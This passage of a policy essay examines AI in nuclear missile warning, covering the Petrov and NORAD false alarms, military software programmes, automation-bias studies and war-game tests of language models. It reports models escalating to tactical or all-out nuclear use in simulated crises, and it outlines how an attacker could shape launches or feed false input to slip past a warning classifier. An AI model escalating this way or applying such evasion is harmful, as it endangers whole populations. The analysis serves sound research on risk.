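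When Jensen and colleagues added sentences to a question saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often. A report of incoming missiles always implies such a danger. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) describes a war game in which three models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the scenarios. Both studies tested what models would do in a crisis, and a model that is too ready to make threats could still be good at recognising a false alarm.

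### Would a machine have done what Petrov did?

In *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, Scharre (2018) writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do", without understanding the consequences.

The first part of this answer is compatible with the machine having been right. A program with the 100-missile rule would have classified the attack as doubtful, faster than Petrov did. Soviet engineers could have conceived of such a program, since their warning system already had a category for "a single target".

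The point about consequences is stronger. If the odds seemed even to Petrov, as he later said, he could still consider during the alarm which mistake would be worse. Programmers can also specify how much worse one mistake is than the other, but they have to do so in advance, without knowing the circumstances of the alarm.

Scharre was writing about the software of 2018. The language models of 2026 do far better on unfamiliar tasks, and one could easily produce Petrov's argument about the five missiles, add the point about the single base and weigh the two mistakes. If someone described the night of 26 September 1983 to such a model, it would very probably give Petrov's answer. That would prove little, because the models were trained on text that includes Petrov's story, and a mention of five missiles and a Soviet bunker is enough to identify it.

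A fairer test would disguise the countries and the date and change one fact at a time. If the warning showed 500 missiles instead of five but the sensors still detected nothing, a model that reasons well should still classify the alarm as false. The test would also need simulated real attacks, including small ones, because the models' training data includes many famous false alarms and no real nuclear missile attack, so a model might have learned to dismiss every warning.

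*AI nuclear integration* tested people and two older language models in a situation like Petrov's, in which an AI system indicated a probable attack but the warning data they could read suggested otherwise. Both models showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Petrov did not accept his system's warning, even though his console showed the highest reliability rating.

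Petrov is a demanding standard for software, however. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) points out that another officer might have trusted the warning system that night. A government that wanted to replace its duty officers with software would need to compare it with a typical officer, and one man's decision doesn't show what a typical officer would do. Better software might also have prevented the alarm, leaving Petrov with no decision to make. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* attributes the alarm to sensors that were not "smart" enough to recognise reflected sunlight, and Soviet engineers later added filters for this purpose.

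### What software would do better

On 3 June 1980, a simple program connected to all the command posts could have detected within a second that SAC's display showed missiles and the others did not. It would have needed no training data or theory of Soviet intentions, because NORAD's data should have been the same everywhere. The klaxon sounded two minutes into the alarm, so an automatic message that NORAD's equipment was faulty could have arrived in time to prevent it. The program would have checked for corroboration rather than plausibility, and it is the clearest case for automation in the four alarms.

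Software also does not get tired. At 6,500 potential missile events a month, a new one arrives about every seven minutes, and almost all are false. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) claims that AI can sort such data in seconds and show operators the most important details first. The company has an interest in saying so because it sells missile-defence systems, but overload is a real problem.

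A fixed rule or an ordinary classifier gives the same answer to the same data at any hour and in any command post. This would have been an improvement on the American system of the 1980s, whose computers could reach different assessments from the same input. But every copy of a program also makes the same mistakes. Agreement among four copies of one classifier therefore adds as little evidence of an attack as agreement among the displays did in November 1979, whereas agreement among four officers who judged the warning independently would add some.

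Agahi suggests that AI could also check sensor readings for signs of a malfunction. This might prevent some alarms, but it would not have prevented any of these four, because the sensors worked each time, even when the satellite detected sunlight in 1983.

### Missile-warning programmes in 2025 and 2026

The software the American armed forces have publicly described is mostly meant to sort and combine sensor data. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp say AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention some progress in protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack.

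The defence company Northrop Grumman developed the false-track software for the Space Force's infrared warning satellites. Northrop director John Stengel told the defence news site C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so operators increasingly need machine learning to cope with them. The American warning system already had this problem in 1980. Northrop aimed to deliver the software in early 2025, and the Space Force expected to accept it for operations by the end of March.

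The Space Force is also replacing the ground system that processes the satellites' data. Sodders explains in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that the new system, FORGE, should combine data from old and new satellites and from sensors on the ground. FORGE's second instalment has entered operational use, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*. Combining data makes corroboration faster but could also weaken it. If every display depends on one combined system, an error in that system could reach every post, and officers would no longer have the direct feeds that exposed the false attack of November 1979.

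The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, is at an early stage of a more ambitious project. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which closed on 24 September 2026, is for software that combines satellite images, radar, video and secret intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The result should reach the display within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software must show its reasoning, its confidence and the origin of its data, which would let an officer check whether two apparent confirmations came from the same source. The unit also favours companies that can produce or use synthetic data, so the problem of simulated attacks is likely to arise too. The call covers missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning.

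Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman has partnered with the AI firm Camgian, and BAE with Scale AI, to add AI to missile defence. Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, also wants AI used for sensing, planning and command. He says in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that the first nation to do this fully and responsibly will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", and that the technology should preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation.

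None of these descriptions includes a program that checks whether a real attacker would launch an attack of the reported size. The false-track software comes closest, but it checks one object at a time, so it would probably have accepted each missile in the 1979 simulation if the tracks were realistic.

### Attacks shaped around the check

If software judged attack size, an enemy who knew the threshold could stay below it. The Soviet Union could have stayed under the 100-missile rule by sending 99 of its largest ICBMs. Their 990 warheads, ten per missile, would have been enough to aim two at each of 495 American silos, nearly half of the total. Counting warheads instead of missiles would not have prevented this in the first minutes, because an infrared satellite detects a missile's motor but not how many warheads it carries.

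The enemy could also divide the attack, because any rule has to count missiles over a set period. If that period were five minutes, groups of 99 missiles launched six minutes apart would all look doubtful. An enemy who did not know the threshold might learn it from spies, or estimate it by launching different numbers of test missiles and watching how the other side reacted.

Although a classifier has no single threshold to discover, an enemy with a copy of it could run thousands of imaginary attacks through it and choose one that it rates as a false alarm. Even without a copy, the enemy could use weapons absent from the classifier's training data. Stengel told C4ISRNET that when countries modify their weapons or develop new ones, engineers have to add them to the training scenarios. An enemy could deceive a language model by writing some of its input, such as a false notice of a scientific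 launch.

These tricks would gain the attacker only a little time. Ground radars would detect the warheads about halfway through an ICBM's flight, and 99 warheads heading for missile silos would be hard to explain as reflections. An attacker who split up the launches would also give the defender more warning of the later groups. The tricks are therefore most useful for a strike that needs only a few minutes.

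### Lowering and raising confidence

Much of the danger depends on how the software can affect confidence in an alarm. One-way software can only lower confidence, by marking the alarm as doubtful. Two-way software can also raise it, for example by reporting that the attack matches a known war plan.

In November 1979 a one-way classifier would have had no effect, because nothing on the display would have triggered a warning of a false alarm. A two-way classifier would have classified the display as almost certainly a Soviet first strike, just as officers at SAC and the NMCC were noticing that their direct feeds showed no missiles. The officers might still have trusted the sensors, but they would have had to overrule two computer systems instead of one.

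When one-way software is wrong, it casts doubt on a real attack. Bombers may take off too late, missiles may be destroyed in their silos, and in a decapitation strike the leaders may die before they act. Submarines at sea could still retaliate. If two-way software wrongly raises confidence in a warning, a government may fire at a country that has not attacked it and start a nuclear war.

The second error is worse, and in peacetime there are far more opportunities to make it because nearly all alarms are false. If the odds that a large reported attack is real are 1 to 1,500, launching on the warning makes sense only if failing to respond to a real attack is more than 1,500 times as bad as starting a war by mistake. If the chance of a real attack rises to 40 per cent in a severe crisis, that threshold falls to 1.5 times. One-way software is therefore much safer in peacetime than in a crisis,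 when an officer relying on it might wrongly dismiss a real attack.

One-way software can also raise confidence indirectly. The false-track study suggested that software could remove 80 per cent of false tracks and keep all the real ones. Any remaining track would be five times as likely to be real as before, with one real event for every 240 false ones instead of every 1,200. An officer who knew this would be right to take an unmarked track more seriously. But in a case like the attack displayed in November 1979, the lack of a mark would mislead the officer, because the software could not have recognised a realistic simulation. The display could reduce this risk by listing what the software had checked, such as whether the counts agreed.

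It also matters whether software labels a doubtful track or hides it, because an officer who never sees a track cannot question the software's judgement of it. Sodders says the Space Force project aims to reduce the number of false events that operators see. Stengel says the software will still show a doubtful object to the operator, who decides.

The Defense Innovation Unit has asked for alerts with confidence scores that can rise or fall. The alerts could go to an analyst who approves each one, to a person who supervises the system, or directly into automated command systems. The call for proposals does not specify which alerts would need a person's approval.

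## People and AI models judging a warning

A person who supervises warning software can stop a false alarm only by disagreeing with the software. American officers overruled their computers within minutes in 1979 and 1980, and Petrov overruled his in 1983. Those computers reported attacks but did not assess whether the attacks made sense. If software did both, the officer would have to overrule two machine judgements, and the second might come with persuasive reasons.

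### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by confirming an attack because the software called it plausible. He makes an error of omission by failing to act because the software raised no alert, for example if it had removed a real missile from his display. Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable than one's own judgement.

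Both faults have cost lives in air defence, where crews also have minutes or less to decide whether a track is an attack. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings, and three people died. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

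The Patriot crews accepted their system's false alarm, whereas the Vincennes crew raised a false alarm that contradicted their system's data. An officer using one-way software, which can only cast doubt on an attack, could repeat the Vincennes crew's mistake by ignoring a correct warning that an alarm was false.

### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could change their answers, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

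How much participants relied on the algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, those with somewhat more about 25 per cent, and those with the most about 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

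In the practice rounds, the average participant identified 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than guessing. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right, so someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. These results therefore show who relies on a machine more clearly than they show how often relying on it leads to mistakes.

More skilled people were less influenced by AI advice. Those who had failed every practice round changed their answers after the advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. Officers in a warning centre get plenty of practice at recognising false alarms but none at recognising a real nuclear attack. They might be confident in dismissing an alarm but much less confident in contradicting software that classified it as real.

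### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice by looking carefully at the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the others.

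These figures understate the risk from wrong advice, because only about half of the advice was wrong. In a statistical model limited to wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this count probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. If every rejection showed distrust, and correct advice came in about half of the trials, the public would have rejected nine out of ten correct suggestions and followed wrong advice almost twice as readily as right advice, which is hard to believe. The study is therefore better evidence that cadets resist wrong advice than that people distrust good advice.

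Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but Kahn and her co-authors say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task during practice, when they got 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how reliable the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent of the time when it was described as still undergoing tests. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate. But Petrov was right to distrust Oko's highest reliability rating, and an officer trained to respect such ratings might have done worse without Petrov's knowledge of the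 equipment.

Other recent work also finds that people trust algorithms less than automation bias implies. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) includes the abstract of a study that found strong algorithm aversion in military decisions, especially when an attack could cause great collateral damage. Explaining the algorithm's advice reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. But Kahn and her co-authors cite research that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. An explanation helps an officer only if it makes bad advice easier to spot as well as good advice more convincing.

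### From a survey to a command post

A warning system would give good advice far more often than these experiments did. In the aircraft test, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right, whereas software that labelled every peacetime alarm false would be right for years. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies. Officers could therefore learn to stop checking good software, and the aircraft test could not have detected this.

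Participants in the test answered before they saw the advice, whereas a duty officer would probably see the missile count and the software's verdict together and so have no earlier judgement to defend. The test also measured only errors of commission. It gave participants no way to notice something the adviser had failed to mention, and such omissions are the danger when software hides doubtful tracks.

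Other differences favour the officer. He has minutes instead of seconds, knows the equipment and can telephone a radar site. He also works with others. If officers at four command posts each had an 8 per cent chance of accepting a wrong verdict, and judged it independently, all four would accept it only about once in 24,000 cases. But their judgements would not be independent if they all saw the same software's verdict and discussed it on one telephone line.

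A survey also cannot reproduce the stakes of a real warning. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks for taking part. Fear of nuclear war might make an officer more careful, or it might make him rely more on a machine that reports high confidence, and researchers cannot ethically run an experiment to find out which.

*AI nuclear integration* is the only one of these studies that used a nuclear warning, and both language models in it showed automation bias. This is weak evidence about trained officers, but it is a reason to test a language model together with a warning system before using the model to check that system's alarms.

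### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested what language models would do in a crisis more often than whether they can recognise a false alarm. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models in war games between eight invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* advised policymakers to be cautious about using such models in military and foreign policy decisions.

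Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers over a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each side then announced an intention and chose an action that could differ from it.

In 95 per cent of the games, which is 20 of the 21, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those meant for the battlefield. This is a stronger result than the nuclear threats that King's College London emphasised in its summary. The models differed in how far they went:

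| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three events, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser step, and each time a random accident in the simulation turned it into all-out war.

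In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A missile warning always comes with a deadline too, but this result may not apply to it. Payne's deadlines meant that a losing side would soon have lost for good, whereas in a false alarm the passing minutes usually bring evidence that nothing is coming. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so Payne could not fully isolate the deadlines' effect.

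Jensen and colleagues found much lower rates in August 2026, using about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, although its predecessor had used tactical weapons in most of Payne's games.

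Neither rate is a fixed property of a model, and part of the gap between them comes from what each study counted. Jensen and his co-authors counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, in which the two sides together made about 31 choices on average. If each choice independently carried only a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of 31-choice games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably because each side in the games had an opponent to beat and reacted to its moves.

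Jensen and his co-authors also found that the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Real differences in doctrine may explain some of this gap. A model that assessed warnings might likewise treat the same five missiles differently depending on which country had supposedly launched them. That would be reasonable if the difference was based on the size of the country's arsenal, but not if it was based on the country's reputation.

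### Choosing to escalate and judging a warning

A decision to retaliate depends on the probability that an attack is real and on how high that probability must be before a government acts. War games mostly test this threshold. A model that recommends nuclear strikes far too readily could still estimate correctly that an alarm is almost certainly false. A model with a strong bias against recommending retaliation could dismiss a real attack because of that bias. Asking a model only for the evidence and a probability would be safer than also asking it to recommend a response.

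The accidents in Payne's simulation come closest to the problem of a false alarm. Each had a small probability of occurring and replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the model whose action was replaced was told, so its opponent could not distinguish an accident from intended escalation. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. The opponent's problem resembles that of January 1995, when the rocket was real but its purpose was unclear. The models never had to judge whether a reported event had happened at all, as was necessary in November 1979.

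One game also shows a limit of the plausibility check. Gemini recognised that GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs might hide a real strike, but predicted another nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 did choose a final nuclear warning, but an accident turned it into an all-out attack that destroyed Gemini. Payne counts the prediction among Gemini's failures because the attack followed, although Gemini had judged its opponent's intention fairly well.

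Judging a warning by whether the attack makes military sense assumes a rational attacker, so it is little help in recognising a launch that nobody in authority intended. Such a launch might well be small and make no military sense. An officer who reported it as a false alarm would be wrong because the missiles were real, even if he was right that the other government had not decided on war.

Most of these studies lack a comparison with human players, who are also an imperfect standard. Payne cites an exception, a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The crisis had no nuclear options, and like the other studies, it tested decisions about force rather than the assessment of a warning.

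Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists. Computer Weekly points out that his study did not directly evaluate how people respond to a machine's advice about nuclear weapons. An experiment more relevant to warning would have an officer and a model judge false and real attacks together, and count how often they accepted a false one or dismissed a real one.

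### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and his co-authors, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. These promises mostly concern the decision to fire, which comes after a person or a machine has assessed the warning.

When President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not mention warning systems. If software classified an attack as certainly real and a president ordered retaliation a minute later, a human would have made the decision, as the two leaders had promised, but he would have relied on software to judge whether the attack was real.

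The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 is more detailed but has much the same gap. Its policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act lists the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decisions. These safeguards all protect the weapons or the orders, so a program that wrongly rated a false attack as plausible would not directly interfere with any of them.

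Britain, France and the United States went further in a joint statement for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. An assessment of attack size informs such a decision, so this wording can cover warning software. But the three governments did not specify how much involvement is enough. A government could argue that an officer who monitors the software's assessments is involved, even if the software has already removed the tracks it classified as false.

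In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain promises to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. This allows for AI in those systems and protects the authority of political leaders, not the judgement of a duty officer. None of these texts expressly requires a person to see a warning before software assesses its size.

American officials have also used narrower language than the 2022 statement. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) quotes a statement that AI should never remove people from the "targeting and employment" of nuclear weapons. Targeting means choosing what one's own weapons will hit, so the phrase, read literally, leaves out the assessment of incoming missiles.

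General rules on military AI are more relevant to the officer's problem. A 2023 political declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people who use military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. That would apply to an officer with a plausibility classifier, but the declaration is not legally binding and does not call for access to the original data. A draft text from United Nations talks in May 2025 also calls for measures against automation bias, but those talks are about autonomous weapons, so they probably would not cover software that only assesses a warning.

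*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states could agree on human involvement with early-warning systems, and that even the United States and China might share an interest in this. To protect the judgement of attack size, such an agreement would have to require more than a human's presence. It could require that officers see every reported launch, including those the software rates as unlikely to be real, and keep a direct feed from the sensors. Neither side could easily verify this in the other's command posts, but each would have a reason to comply because its own false alarms endanger it too.

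### The case for human judgement and its cost in time

Harold Brown had confidence in "human safeguards" because people had information that the faulty computer lacked. This is still the best reason to leave the judgement of attack size to them. Petrov considered that the satellites had been rushed into service, a fact no data feed would have contained. Officers can also ask whether a test is under way or whether the other command posts see the same thing. A program can do so only if someone has given it the means.

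Another reason is that officers need practice. If software had settled four-fifths of the 147 possible threats that American officers handled in 1979 and the first half of 1980, the officers would have judged only the hardest 29 or so. They would have had less experience to draw on when the software failed.

Human judgement has serious weaknesses, however. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, warns that mental shortcuts become especially dangerous in crises, when information is incomplete and the consequences are grave. Someone who expects war may see an attack in any ambiguous report, while someone who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss the real one. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the optimists' argument that AI could reduce both mistakes because it can process far more data quickly.

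The pessimists reply that automation causes accidents of its own. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, also warns that AI advice may speed up decisions to use force and push leaders towards escalation. Such advice could undermine human judgement even where the rules formally preserve it.

Leaving the judgement to people takes more time. The conference of November 1979 took almost six minutes to dismiss a warning that software with the same sensor data could have dismissed in seconds. Five minutes is less than a fifth of the 27 minutes' warning that a satellite might provide before ICBMs land, but half of a ten-minute warning of a submarine attack. If a leader expects to have only three to seven minutes to decide, a five-minute delay could use up all of that time.

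The delay matters only for actions that have to wait for the officers' judgement. Crews can start their engines while officers are still judging an alarm, as they did in June 1980, and submarines at sea can retaliate much later. The delay mainly hinders launch on warning and leaders who need to escape a decapitation strike. A government that did not plan to launch before impact could let its officers take several more minutes.

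A faster judgement of attack size would also come before the radars could detect an ICBM attack. If there is time, waiting for the radars is more useful than judging size instantly, because sensors that detect nothing are much stronger evidence of a false alarm than the size of the reported attack.

Software could still save time without taking over the judgement. It could compare the displays and assemble the sensor readings in the first seconds, leaving the officer more time to telephone radar sites and question the result. To limit automation bias, he could take a few seconds to record his own view of the attack size before seeing the software's assessment, the order used in the aircraft test. If the two disagreed, he would know to look for the reason. Even if they agreed, he would still need the sensor readings, because he and the software might have learned what an attack looks like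 from the same exercises.
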